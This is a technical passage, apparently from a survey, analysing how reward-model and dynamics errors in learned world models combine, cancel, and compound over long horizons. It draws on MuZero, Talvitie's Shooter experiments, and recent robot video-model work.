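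Mannor and colleagues measured these effects on data from a mail-order catalogue company, with 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. They sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent, and treated the model fitted to all the data as the truth. That model gave an average value of $28.54 per customer at γ = 0.98. They then split the data into 250 parts and fitted a model to each. The estimates averaged $28.65, a bias of 11 cents, with a standard deviation of 97 cents. In a second test with 100 parts, the bias rose from 0.12% of the value at γ = 0.5 to 2.38% at γ = 0.996, while the standard deviation rose from 3.57% to 5.26%. The bias includes the effect of transition errors alone as well as the effect of their correlation with reward errors.

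As data accumulate, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the smallest number of samples for any state and action that the policy uses. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) concluded that correcting the bias is not useful because the noise is larger. That is sensible advice for a table of counts and a policy fixed in advance, but it carries over poorly to a neural success detector that has never seen a red cup, because the detector's error has a definite direction and stays the same in every rollout.

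### Cancellation and its exchange rate

A systematic reward error and a systematic dynamics error can cancel exactly. In the two-state example at γ = 0.9, the real value of holding the cup is 10. If the learned dynamics slip with probability 0.01 and the detector gives a reward of 1 + x for a held cup, the learned value is (1 + x)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = (1 + x)/0.109. This equals 10 when x = 0.09, so a 9% overestimate of the reward offsets the learned model's 1% slip probability.

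In general, the overpayment that hides a leak of δ is

x = δ × γ/(1−γ).

The factor γ/(1−γ) is an exchange rate between the two kinds of error. It is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and about 332 at the discount of 0.997 used for Dreamer 4. It equals γH, the extra factor that transition error carries in the classical bound. With long horizons, a reward model has to be very wrong to hide even a small error in the dynamics. (A reward of 1.09 lies outside the usual range. Halving every reward in the example brings it back inside and leaves the percentages unchanged.)

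For a single policy, a repair of this kind is always available. Choose any learned dynamics P̂, however bad, and set

r̂ = V − γP̂V.

The real value V then satisfies the learned Bellman equation, V = r̂ + γP̂V, so V̂ = V in every state. In the cup example, the formula gives 10 − 0.9 × 0.99 × 10 = 1.09, as before. A learned model can therefore pass any test of one policy's value even if its dynamics are unrelated to the real ones.

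But the repair works for only one policy and one discount. At γ = 0.99, the same learned world gives a value of 1.09/0.0199, or about 55, while the real value is 100.

Changing the policy is just as damaging. Suppose the robot can hold the cup with a gentle or a firm grip, and neither ever slips in reality. The firm grip scuffs the cup and earns 0.95 per step instead of 1, so at γ = 0.9 the real values are 10 for the gentle grip and 9.5 for the firm one. In the learned world only the gentle grip slips, and the detector adds 0.09 per step for any held cup. The two errors cancel for the gentle grip, whose learned value is exactly 10. The firm grip has only the reward error, so its learned value is 1.04/0.1 = 10.4, and training in this world would pick the worse grip.

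### Value equivalence

Some researchers see this freedom as useful, because a model need not reproduce everything else about the world if only values matter for choosing actions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) calls a model proper value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the right value to every policy in the set. The leaky model with inflated rewards from the two-state example qualifies when there is only one action, because it gives the right value to the only possible policy. It no longer qualifies once the firm grip is added as a second action.

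Proper value equivalence relaxes an earlier definition, which required the model's Bellman update, r̂ + γP̂v, to match the real one, r + γPv, for chosen functions v. If the updates must match for every policy and every function, no errors can cancel, because setting v = 0 forces the rewards to agree and varying v then forces the dynamics to agree. Proper value equivalence requires a match only at each policy's true value function. Many wrong models can satisfy this, even for all policies at once, including a video model that is wrong only about clouds that never affect the reward.

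Grimm and colleagues prove that a model with the right value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) is good enough for planning. Some deterministic policy is always optimal in the real world, and the model gives that policy its true value. A deterministic policy that is optimal in the model must have at least as high a value there, and because that value is also its true value, the policy is optimal in the real world too. They also show that the condition cannot be weakened without further knowledge, because if the model is wrong about a single deterministic policy, that policy may be the only optimal one, and a planner may never find it.

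A value-equivalent model can predict the wrong next states and still give the right value. Suppose a robot tosses a cup that lands half the time on a shelf, worth 10, and half the time on the floor, worth 0. A deterministic model that always puts the cup on a low table worth 5 gives the toss the right value, even though its total variation distance from the true dynamics is 1, the maximum. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a deterministic substitute exists when the states form a connected space and the functions involved are continuous. A model like Dreamer's, which learns the whole distribution of next states, needs randomness here, but a value-aware model doesn't. The substitute is tied to one value function. If the robot later learns to retrieve cups from the floor, the floor is worth more, and the table's value may no longer equal the average of the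 shelf's and the floor's.

### What MuZero's model gets right

MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known test of the idea. Its model predicts rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but not the next screen. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a loss for proper value equivalence, so a low enough training loss would guarantee accurate values for the policies that the second loss covers.

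He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurate the model's values are. They trained 30 agents each on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all with deterministic dynamics. For the policy that gathered the training data, the values were almost exact over short horizons, and the errors grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The errors were also larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to choose. Models from early in training had large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

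He and colleagues then let MuZero plan with its model but without its policy prior, the learned preference that steers the search towards familiar actions. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. The prior seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. They measured the error in total value, so we can't tell from their results how much of MuZero's accuracy comes from reward and transition errors cancelling each other. The results do suggest that value equivalence, as trained in practice, holds mainly near the policy that produced the data.

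The loss has a separate problem when the learned dynamics are random. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that comparing values at single sampled states adds an unwanted term to the loss, the variance of the value over the model's own predictions. Training then favours models that are less random than the real environment, even with plentiful data. The variance can be estimated by drawing more samples from the model and then subtracted, and they prove that this corrects the loss for learning the model. MuZero also uses the loss to learn its value function, which remains biased even if the learned dynamics are perfect.

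### Errors that cancel between policies

Choosing between policies requires only the difference between their values. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) applies the exact identity from the previous section to two policies and subtracts. If the average error is the same for both policies, each measured under its own real occupancy, the learned world gives the right difference, even if both values are badly wrong. For example, a reward model that gives 0.05 too much at every step raises every policy's estimated value by 5 at H = 100 without changing their ranking.

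This can fail when episodes end, because an overpayment that stops at termination favours policies that take longer to finish.

Ariq and Ahmad tested 45 policies on each of two simulated locomotion tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk, using a learned dynamics model and 500-step rollouts. The model ranked the policies well, with a Kendall's τ (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.96 on cheetah-run and 0.80 on walker-walk. For pairs of policies from the same training run, the error in the estimated difference in value was 67% of the two separate errors combined on cheetah-run, but only 11% on walker-walk. On walker-walk, errors cancelled more for same-run pairs than for other pairs, and 4% of same-run pairs were in the wrong order, against 19% of pairs from different random seeds. On cheetah-run, errors cancelled slightly less for same-run pairs than for others.

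This kind of cancellation holds on average over many rollouts. When Ariq and Ahmad started two policies from the same initial state, the model's errors on them were almost uncorrelated (correlations of 0.007 and 0.090). Different policies soon reach different states, where the model makes different mistakes.

### Reward errors that do no harm until the dynamics are wrong

One class of reward error leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in every environment. Suppose the reward may depend on the next state, and the reward model adds a term built from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state:

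r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the potential Φ of each state after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount. Only the starting state's term, −Φ(s₀), remains, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. In reward shaping, engineers add such terms deliberately to give an agent credit for progress before it reaches the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that these terms preserve the optimal policies and that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

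The argument never mentions the transition probabilities, so it works equally well in a learned world, provided that the reward model scores the transitions that the learned dynamics actually generate. Trouble starts when someone replaces the shaped reward with its average over next states. A reward model with inputs s and a only, trained on real data, learns

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(PΦ)(s, a) − Φ(s),

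where PΦ is the average potential of the next state under the real dynamics. In the real world this is still harmless. In the learned world the next states follow P̂, the sum no longer cancels, and an extra error appears:

γH × E_d̂[(P − P̂)Φ].

This is the interaction term for a shaping error, and it depends on the policy.

For the cup, let Φ be 10 when the cup is held and 0 when it has fallen, with γ = 0.99. The real cup always stays in the hand, so the averaged shaping term is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step. Over a real rollout, the discounted sum is −10, which equals −Φ(s₀), as it should. Suppose the simulated cup slips with probability 0.01 per step. A reward model that takes each transition as input gives −10 on the step when the cup falls, so the total is still −10. The averaged reward is still −0.1 on that step, so its expected total is −5.03. The difference of 4.97 is a bonus for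 policies that let the simulated cup slip.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In any one environment, the same behaviour is optimal for a reward and for shaped versions of it, so the inferred reward may contain shaping that depends on that environment's dynamics. If the dynamics change, the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward may no longer be optimal for the true one. Fu et al. address this by making the learned reward depend only on the current state. They prove that, if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics satisfy a technical condition, a state-only reward that yields the right optimal policy in one environment does so under all dynamics. The proof doesn't cover tasks whose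 true reward depends on the action, such as those that penalise energy use.

Keeping the next state as an input also avoids the averaging, but a simple comparison of r̂ with r can then overstate the harm, because it counts shaping as error. Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, measure the distance between two reward functions after removing any shaping. An earlier method, EPIC, removes it by scoring transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, many of them physically impossible. Wulfe and colleagues point out that a reward learned for a home robot is likely to be meaningless when the robot teleports across a room. Their measure, DARD, draws next states from a transition model, so the reward model scores mostly plausible transitions. Shaping cancels even if the transition model is inaccurate, but an inaccurate model can still spoil the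 comparison by producing next states where the reward model's output means little.

*STARC* (2023) notes that DARD does not remove S′-redistribution, the kind of reward change behind the failure in the cup example. S′-redistribution moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average under the true dynamics the same. Replacing a reward with its average over next states is one such change. Whether a comparison should ignore these changes depends on where the reward will be used, because they change no policy's value under P but can under P̂. *STARC* also notes that nobody has proved that a small DARD distance limits how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward can be.

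## What happens when the reward model scores states that reality never produces?

Splitting the value error into a reward part, a dynamics part and an interaction term requires the reward error e = r̂ − r to be defined in every state the policy visits, including those the learned dynamics model generates. Many generated states have no true reward r, so e is undefined there.

### A picture without a true reward

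Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, explains the difficulty with a simplified video game, Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets up at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and earns 20 for hitting a target's bullseye or 10 for hitting it anywhere else. A target explodes when hit, and the picture of the explosion shows which reward the agent got.

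Suppose a learned dynamics model of a shooting game predicts each pixel of the next frame from a patch of the current frame, 7 pixels wide and 5 high, centred on that pixel. For some of the target's pixels, the patch is too short to include the bullet underneath, so the model draws the explosion with some pixels wrong. The real game never produces this frame. What reward should the agent get for it?

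No recording of real play contains the picture, so real data can't determine what reward it should get. The game's rules can't either, because a reward function that is right on every screen the game can produce is perfect whatever value it gives to other screens. Talvitie suggests that 20 is the best value for planning, because the real shot would have hit the bullseye. But that depends on how this model fails. If another model produced the same picture after a miss, the best value would be 0.

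The gap between V̂ and V is still well defined when the reward model scores impossible states. It equals H × (E_d̂[r̂] − E_d[r]), and the second average covers only states that the policy really visits. But the split between reward error and dynamics error is arbitrary, because it depends on the value of r that the analyst assigns to impossible states. If a detector gives an impossible picture a reward of 1, an analyst who sets r to 0 there counts that reward as reward error, while one who sets r to 1 counts it as dynamics error. The simulation lemma holds either way, as long as ε_r is computed with the same r. The most convenient choice is to set r equal to r̂ in all impossible states, so that ε_r covers only states where someone can check the reward. The transition error then has to account for everything that happens after the learned world leaves reality, and the lemma's bound assumes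 the worst case there.

Some generated states are possible in general but not after the state and action that precede them. *MEND* (2026), a method for detecting and correcting hallucination in world models, calls a predicted state hallucinated if the real environment has a negligible chance of reaching it from the current state under the chosen action. A cup in the gripper after a failed grasp fits this definition, even though cups in grippers are common and have a true reward. Even a perfect success detector would reward the failed attempt, because it scores the image correctly. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) therefore recommends judging both whether the task succeeded in a generated rollout and whether the video is faithful.

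### The standard bound assumes the worst

Talvitie starts from a bound with two terms. Let rewards lie between 0 and M, and let a rollout last T steps. Then

|V̂ − V| ≤ Σₜ γ^t × (average of |r − r̂| over real states at step t) + M Σₜ γ^t × (L1 distance between the real and the generated state distributions at step t).

The derivation adds and subtracts the learned reward averaged over real states. This splits the value error into a reward term and a dynamics term, with the interaction between reward and dynamics errors included in the dynamics term. The reward term measures the reward model's error on real states, where engineers usually test it. The dynamics term replaces every r̂ with the maximum, M, so it counts each wrong state as the largest possible error, whatever the reward model returns there.

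The cup that turns red shows how much the bound can overstate the value error. Suppose γ is still 0.99 and the cup still has a 1% chance per step of turning red in the learned model, but the detector now gives 1 for a held cup of either colour. Then V̂ = V = 100 over a long rollout, so the value error is zero. The reward term is also zero, but the state term is 2 × 49.75 = 99.5. The bound therefore allows an error almost as large as the value itself.

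### Comparing rewards along parallel rollouts

Talvitie's replacement compares rewards and leaves out the question of whether the states match.

1. Start the real environment and the learned world in the same state, with the same first action.
2. Draw the later actions from a rollout policy that ignores the state, for example uniformly at random, and apply the same sequence in both.
3. At each step, compare the real reward r(sₜ, aₜ) in the real state sₜ with the learned reward r̂(zₜ, aₜ) in the generated state zₜ.

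The discounted sum of the average absolute differences is the hallucinated reward error, and it bounds the value error:

|V̂ − V| ≤ Σₜ γ^t × (average of |r(sₜ, aₜ) − r̂(zₜ, aₜ)|).

In the proof, pairing the two runs changes neither the average real reward nor the average learned reward, so the difference between the averages equals the average difference over pairs. The absolute value of that average difference is at most the average of the absolute differences.

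In the red cup example with the colour-blind detector, both rewards in every pair are 1, so the new bound is 0. If the detector instead gives red cups a reward of 0, the new bound is 49.75, which is exactly the value error.

Talvitie also proves that the hallucinated reward error never exceeds a common form of the two-term bound, whose second term is 2M times the discounted chance, at each step of the generated rollout, that the learned dynamics fail to produce the state the real environment reaches next. The proof splits the pairs (sₜ, zₜ) into those that match and those that differ.

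- If zₜ = sₜ, the difference in rewards is the ordinary reward error on a real state. The first term of the old bound already includes this error for all real states, so the matching pairs cannot add up to more.
- If zₜ ≠ sₜ, the difference is at most M. Because the real dynamics are deterministic, there is only one correct next state, and the chance of a mismatch at one step is the chance that the learned dynamics missed that state from the previous generated one. The second term of the old bound multiplies the same chance by 2M.

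The result does not extend to the version with the L1 distance. Suppose that, from the second action on, the learned dynamics confuse left with right, while the rollout policy chooses between them at random. The real and learned dynamics then produce identical state distributions and the value error is zero, but paired runs end up on opposite sides and can earn different rewards. Talvitie prefers the paired version because the distance between whole distributions is hard to use as a training objective.

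The new bound contains no term for the dynamics, so dynamics unrelated to the real environment could in principle give the best reward predictions, as with the value-equivalent models used in MuZero. But if the dynamics model only repeats one state, the reward model has no useful information to learn from, and its error may be irreducible. Talvitie also expects sequences of rewards to be harder to learn than sequences of states when rewards are rare. The practical approach is therefore to train the dynamics model to predict states, then fit the reward model to the states it generates.

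### Random outcomes and policies that look

The theory assumes deterministic real dynamics and a rollout policy that is blind, meaning that it chooses actions without looking at the state.

Suppose a real cup slips half the time at the first grip, and the learned dynamics match that probability. Paired runs still disagree half the time, so the hallucinated reward error is large even though the learned dynamics are perfect. Training on these pairs would make the reward model worse. A generated cup still in the hand would have the label 1 in half of the pairs and 0 in the other half, and so would a generated cup on the floor. The reward model would learn to predict 0.5 for both, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish success from failure.

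The policy must be blind because one that reacts to what it sees would choose different actions in the two runs as soon as they diverged. Talvitie argues that the assumptions are milder than they look, because uniformly random rollouts are common in this kind of planning and many environments that seem random, such as Atari games, are deterministic but too complex to model. This argument is weaker for robots trained in generated video, whose policies respond to every frame. Engineers can still replay a recorded sequence of real actions in the learned world and pair the results with the recording, though this tests the reward model only on actions that someone has already tried.

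### The three Shooter experiments

Talvitie tested three reward functions. The perfect one was written from the game's rules. It checked the three target positions for explosions, gave the matching reward and subtracted 1 for a shot. The other two were learned, one from real screens with their real rewards and the other from generated screens, each labelled with the reward that the real game gave at the same step of the parallel rollout. Both learned functions were linear in 3-by-3 pixel patterns, which are enough to represent the true reward exactly.

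DAgger-MC trained the dynamics model on real screens only. Hallucinated DAgger-MC (H-DAgger-MC) instead used generated screens as input and the real next screen as the target, which teaches the model to recover from its own mistakes.

In each iteration, the algorithm collected 500 training rollouts, updated its models and made a new plan. The planner simulated 50 random 20-step rollouts for each available action and chose the action with the highest average return. Talvitie scored each plan by its discounted return over 30 steps of the real game, with γ = 0.9, averaged over 50 trials. The table gives the results for H-DAgger-MC.

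| Version of Shooter | Perfect reward | Reward trained on real states | Reward trained on generated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 patch, large enough | slightly worse than DAgger-MC | better than the perfect reward | about as good as DAgger-MC |
| Bullseyes move from side to side | much better than DAgger-MC, but the worst of the three | better than the perfect reward | best |
| 7×5 patch, too small | fails | poor | about as good as planning with a perfect model |

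With the larger patch, an exact model was possible, and DAgger-MC did about as well as planning with a perfect model. H-DAgger-MC had noisier training data, so its dynamics were slightly less accurate. The perfect reward function detects hits by matching exact pictures, which flawed rollouts produce less often, so it missed some hits. The reward function trained on real screens happened to generalize to the flawed pictures, but its training did not ensure this.

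In the second version, the model had only the current frame as input, so it could not determine which way a bullseye was moving. It could predict every other pixel, but the errors spread during rollouts and DAgger-MC failed badly. Training the reward model on generated screens raised even DAgger-MC above random play.

The small patch is the clearest test. H-DAgger-MC kept the rollouts stable but produced malformed explosions, so the perfect reward function, which recognized only real explosions, kept missing hits. With the same dynamics and planner, only the reward model trained on the malformed explosions recovered the lost performance, nearly matching ideal planning.

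Talvitie tested the algorithm under favorable conditions. Shooter is a small deterministic game, the algorithm could reset it to chosen states, and nearly half of the training rollouts started from states that an optimal player visits or reaches one step later. The accompanying guarantee of a good policy in the limit holds if this exploration covers the states a good policy would visit, the planner's own error is small, the learning algorithms keep improving, and some available reward model has low hallucinated reward error. The guarantee no longer requires accurate dynamics, but it doesn't ensure the best pair of models, because the dynamics model is trained without regard to the reward model.

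### If the reward model is smooth

Smoothness is another way to control the score of a generated state, and it needs no parallel runs for training. Let r̂ be L-Lipschitz in the state. At step t, compare the learned reward of the generated state zₜ with the true reward of the real state sₜ by going through r̂(sₜ, aₜ):

|r̂(zₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ)| ≤ |r̂(zₜ, aₜ) − r̂(sₜ, aₜ)| + |r̂(sₜ, aₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ)| ≤ L × ‖zₜ − sₜ‖ + ε_r.

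The state drift is the distance ‖zₜ − sₜ‖ between the imagined state zₜ and the real state sₜ. Here the reward error ε_r enters only at the real state, so we can estimate it from real data. We don't need to define a true reward for an impossible state, because the reward model's smoothness keeps the score of such a state close to that of a nearby real one.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* carries this through a whole rollout under a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose each step adds at most ε to the drift and the learned dynamics do not amplify drift that is already there. After t steps the drift is at most tε, and the undiscounted return over T steps is off by at most

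LεT(T − 1)/2 + ε_r T,

which grows as LεT² + ε_r T. The quadratic term is a product of the reward model's steepness and the dynamics error. Take a robot whose simulated position drifts by 1 mm per step, a reward that falls by 2 per metre and a reward error of 0.01. Over 50 steps the drift contributes up to 2.45 and the reward error up to 0.5. If the reward falls by 20 per metre, the drift contributes up to 24.5, although neither the dynamics nor the accuracy on real states has changed.

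This analysis fits success detectors badly because a detector that outputs 0 or 1 jumps at its threshold, so no finite L covers it. A drift of one millimetre can turn a failure into a success. Even for a graded score, L has to hold in the space where the drift is measured, and a small change in pixels can greatly change a neural network's output.

### A detector that fails on drifted frames

Suppose a robot's policy never succeeds at its task. A success detector judges the last frame of each attempt, and tests on recorded failures show that it wrongly reports success 2% of the time. At each step, generated video has a 1% chance of drifting into frames no camera would record, and it never recovers. The detector wrongly reports success on 30% of such frames, but nobody has measured this rate.

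Over 50 steps, the chance of no drift is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The apparent success rate is therefore

0.605 × 2% + 0.395 × 30% ≈ 13%.

The figure would be 2% if the dynamics were exact. It would also be 2% if the detector had a 2% false-positive rate on drifted frames too, however often the video drifted. The extra 11 points are the chance of drift, 0.395, times the gap between the two false-positive rates, 0.28. This is the interaction term again, and halving either factor halves it.

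The chance of drift may also depend on the policy. If training leads the policy to actions that always make the video drift, its apparent success rises to 30% while its real success stays at zero. Training would favour this policy over one that never causes drift and really succeeds 10% of the time, because the second policy would score only about 12% even if the detector recognized every real success.

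The example is optimistic in assuming that the detector judges each attempt only once. Some systems count an attempt as a success if any short clip within it passes. With ten drifted clips and an independent 30% false-positive rate on each, at least one would pass falsely 97% of the time. Overlapping clips are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, though still above the 30% for a single clip. The 2% may be optimistic too, since *FailBench* (2026) found that vision-language detectors judging recorded attempts performed close to chance when success depended on physical contact.

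### Reward models in current systems

Many systems still train the reward model on real data alone, as Hafner and colleagues did for Dreamer 4. *Dream to Remember* trains its classifiers on demonstrations, using states after task completion as positive examples and a sample of the other states as negatives. Demonstrations normally succeed, so the negatives mostly show tasks still in progress, and none are generated by the world model. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the same method uses no learned reward because the world model there is not accurate enough to optimize a policy inside it.

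Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, trained a video classifier on real successes and failures and used it to score imagined attempts, counting an attempt as a success if any clip passed a threshold. The classifier reached an F1 score above 0.95 on every task (F1 combines the share of successes found with the share of reported successes that are correct). If that score was measured on real clips, it doesn't show how accurately the classifier scores generated ones. They also fine-tuned the world model on the policy's own attempts, since a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations cannot simulate failures faithfully. The fine-tuned model still misses some failures. In one example, a robot has to fit a square piece onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance, and the generated video is accurate until the last frame, where it fails to show the square getting stuck. Zhu and colleagues report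 that such misses are rare on their validation data.

A better detector might not help with that video, since a person could make the same mistake. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the error that remains when people judge the videos. It compared human verdicts on world-model videos of 240 action sequences, drawn from four robot policies, with the outcomes in a physics simulator. For the baseline model, the fitted success rate in the videos was 0.919 times the simulator success rate plus 0.087, so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The excess came largely from failed grasps that the video showed as completed. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

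*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tests for the same bias by checking whether the prediction for a failing action is closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. Training on such pairs of successes and failures made the predicted value more sensitive to changes in action on a coffee-mug task not included in the initial pairs. However, choosing actions by that value produced no statistically significant improvement in the robot's success.

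Other methods try to keep the scored frames close to reality. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts some imagined rollouts near critical moments, especially the current policy's failures, so that fewer generated steps separate a real frame from the reward. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) predicts frames and binary rewards together from the video model's internal representation, on the grounds that rewards computed from inaccurate frames are unreliable.

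*HaWMPO* (2026) comes closer to Talvitie's pairing. It generates video from recorded actions, compares each clip with the real footage, and trains a second model to predict how unreliable a clip is. It then uses that prediction to adjust the reward. The comparison uses image similarity, depth, motion and picture quality, so it penalizes background errors that don't affect the task. Talvitie's bound would treat those errors as harmless if the reward were still correct.

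The nearest modern counterpart to Talvitie's method is *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026). Kong, Xu and colleagues built 32,000 pairs, each matching an imagined video with an execution of the same actions in the LIBERO simulator, which stands in for reality. Each execution lasted at most eight control commands. The reward model took the imagined video, the instruction and the actions as input, and its target score for progress, correctness, handling, safety and stability came from the execution.

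They then tested whether the model could pick the best of five candidate actions from 384 starting states. Given only the first image, the instruction and the actions, it picked the best candidate 29.95% of the time. Adding imagined video raised this to 33.07%, and adding video of the actual execution raised it to 50.52%. Training on generated states therefore did not close the gap between imagined and real video. A reward model can learn that a malformed explosion indicates a hit if the two still occur together, but it cannot recover an outcome that the generated video does not contain.

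Selecting the trajectory with the highest predicted score replaced the existing one in 310 of the 384 cases, and 219 of the replacements were worse. The average quality still rose from 0.444 to 0.460 because the improvements were larger than the losses.

Kong and colleagues added an auditor, a second model trained on separate pairs to recognize cases where the predicted score was high and the real one low. With the auditor and a minimum predicted improvement, replacements fell to 111, of which 59 were worse, and average quality stayed the same. Robot policies trained on the selected executions succeeded 76.25% of the time, compared with 74.23% when selecting by predicted score alone and 73.25% with no replacements. These policies learned only from executed trajectories, so an overestimated reward could cause a poor example to be selected but could not put an impossible state into the training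 data.

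## How fast does the error grow with the length of the task?

Analyses seem to disagree about how the value error of a learned world model grows with the horizon. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) calls a quadratic dependence typical. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes the dependence as linear and says this is the best one can hope for in general. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees that hardly depend on the horizon.

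These claims are compatible. The quadratic and linear claims describe the same bound in different units. The horizon-free guarantees are about how much data an agent needs, and they allow the transition error δ to shrink as tasks get longer.

### Quadratic and linear growth are the same bound

If the reward at each step can be up to 1, the simulation lemma's classical bound on the value error is ε_r H + γδH². Dividing by the largest possible value, H, gives a relative bound of ε_r + γδH, in which the reward part doesn't grow with the horizon and the transition part grows linearly. Jiang writes the lemma with the maximum value as a separate factor and counts only the remaining dependence on the horizon.

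The table shows both parts as shares of the maximum value, for ε_r = 0.05 and δ = 0.001. The last column uses Lobel and Parr's tight bound with exact rewards.

| H | Reward part | Transition part, classical | Transition part, tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 1,000% | 90.9% |

The growth rate depends on the product δH, which is roughly the number of dynamics mistakes to expect within one effective horizon. When δH is well below 1, the absolute error can grow as H². Once it is well above 1, the agent may have lost nearly all the value it could have obtained, and the absolute error grows only as H because the maximum possible value also grows as H.

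Many tasks give a total reward of at most 1, however long they last. If that total is spread evenly, each step gives at most 1/H, and the bound above is divided by H. If a judge instead scores the whole attempt once, after T steps, the transition part is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T, or about Tδ when Tδ is small, and the reward part is the judge's error on that one score. In both cases, the transition part has one more factor of the horizon than the reward part.

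A success detector that passes an attempt as soon as any frame looks successful is an exception, because its false positives accumulate with length.

### When small displacements fade

Timor and colleagues' bound for deterministic dynamics uses distance instead of total variation, and it implies a different rate of error growth. The bound depends on the Lipschitz constants L_f, L_r and L_π of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. Let κ = L_f(1 + L_π). The proof compares a real and an imagined rollout that start from the same state.

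1. Each imagined step adds a new displacement of at most ε_dyn.
2. The dynamics carry the old displacement forward and can stretch it by L_f. The policy also sees a displaced state and may choose a different action, which raises the factor to κ.
3. After t steps the rollouts are therefore at most ε_dyn(1 + κ + … + κ^(t−1)) apart.
4. The true reward differs between the two rollouts by at most L_r(1 + L_π) times that distance, and the reward model adds at most ε_r.
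5. The discounted sum over all steps is the bound, written here with κ.

|V̂ − V| ≤ H ε_r + γH × L_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γκ) × ε_dyn

If κ is below 1, old displacements fade and the total drift levels off, so the value error grows only linearly in H and stops growing as a fraction of the maximum value. If κ = 1, every displacement persists and the error grows quadratically, as in the classical bound. If κ is above 1, the drift grows exponentially, and the discounted sum of errors stays finite only if γκ < 1, meaning the discount shrinks later steps faster than the drift grows.

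For example, take γ = 0.99, a position error of 1 mm per step, and L_r(1 + L_π) = 2 per metre. The maximum value is 100.

| κ | Largest value error from the dynamics |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 19.8 |
| 1.005 | 39.2 |
| 1.01 | 1,980 |
| 1.0102 or more | no bound |

The margin above 1 is only 1/(H − 1), so it shrinks as the horizon H grows. Timor and colleagues leave the case γκ ≥ 1 open.

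That case may be the usual one in robotics. If a cup on a table is displaced by a millimetre, it is still displaced by a millimetre one step later, so L_f is at least 1. The condition then requires L_π below about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, which means the policy can hardly react to what it sees. Lipschitz constants also have no sign, so a policy that pushes the cup back has the same L_π as one that pushes it equally far in the wrong direction, and the formula counts the correction as an additional error.

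In the proof, L_f and L_r are constants of the real dynamics and the real reward, so the proof doesn't directly support the recommendation Timor and colleagues base on it, which is to make the learned models smoother. Swapping the real and learned models in the argument does support it, because the same formula then holds with the constants of the learned models, which an engineer can control. The swapped argument also requires the reward error only at states the real rollout visits, where it can be measured.

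Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 small problems. It always held, but the median bound was about 65 times the actual gap. The median was 29 times the gap in the 375 linear control problems with quadratic rewards and about 286 times in the 150 synthetic problems. In about two thirds of the synthetic problems, the gap was below 1% of the bound, and in the rest it was more than half the bound. The median ratio is therefore a poor guide to any single problem. The paper pools its medians and maxima across horizons, so they don't show whether the actual gap grows with H as the bound does.

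### The loss may matter more than the horizon

Model-based reinforcement learning has a reputation for errors that compound badly. Jiang argues that the horizon can't explain this, because the error of almost every algorithm that learns from single transitions, including many that use no model, grows at least linearly with the horizon. The more likely cause is the quantity that the horizon multiplies.

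The simulation lemma needs a small total variation error at each step. Maximum likelihood training, which picks the model that gives the recorded next states the highest probability, can deliver this. With enough data and a model class that contains the truth, it makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution small, and Pinsker's inequality then gives

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

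For instance, a KL divergence of 0.0002 per step guarantees δ ≤ 0.01. The bound holds on average over the training data, so it is useful only for policies that the data cover.

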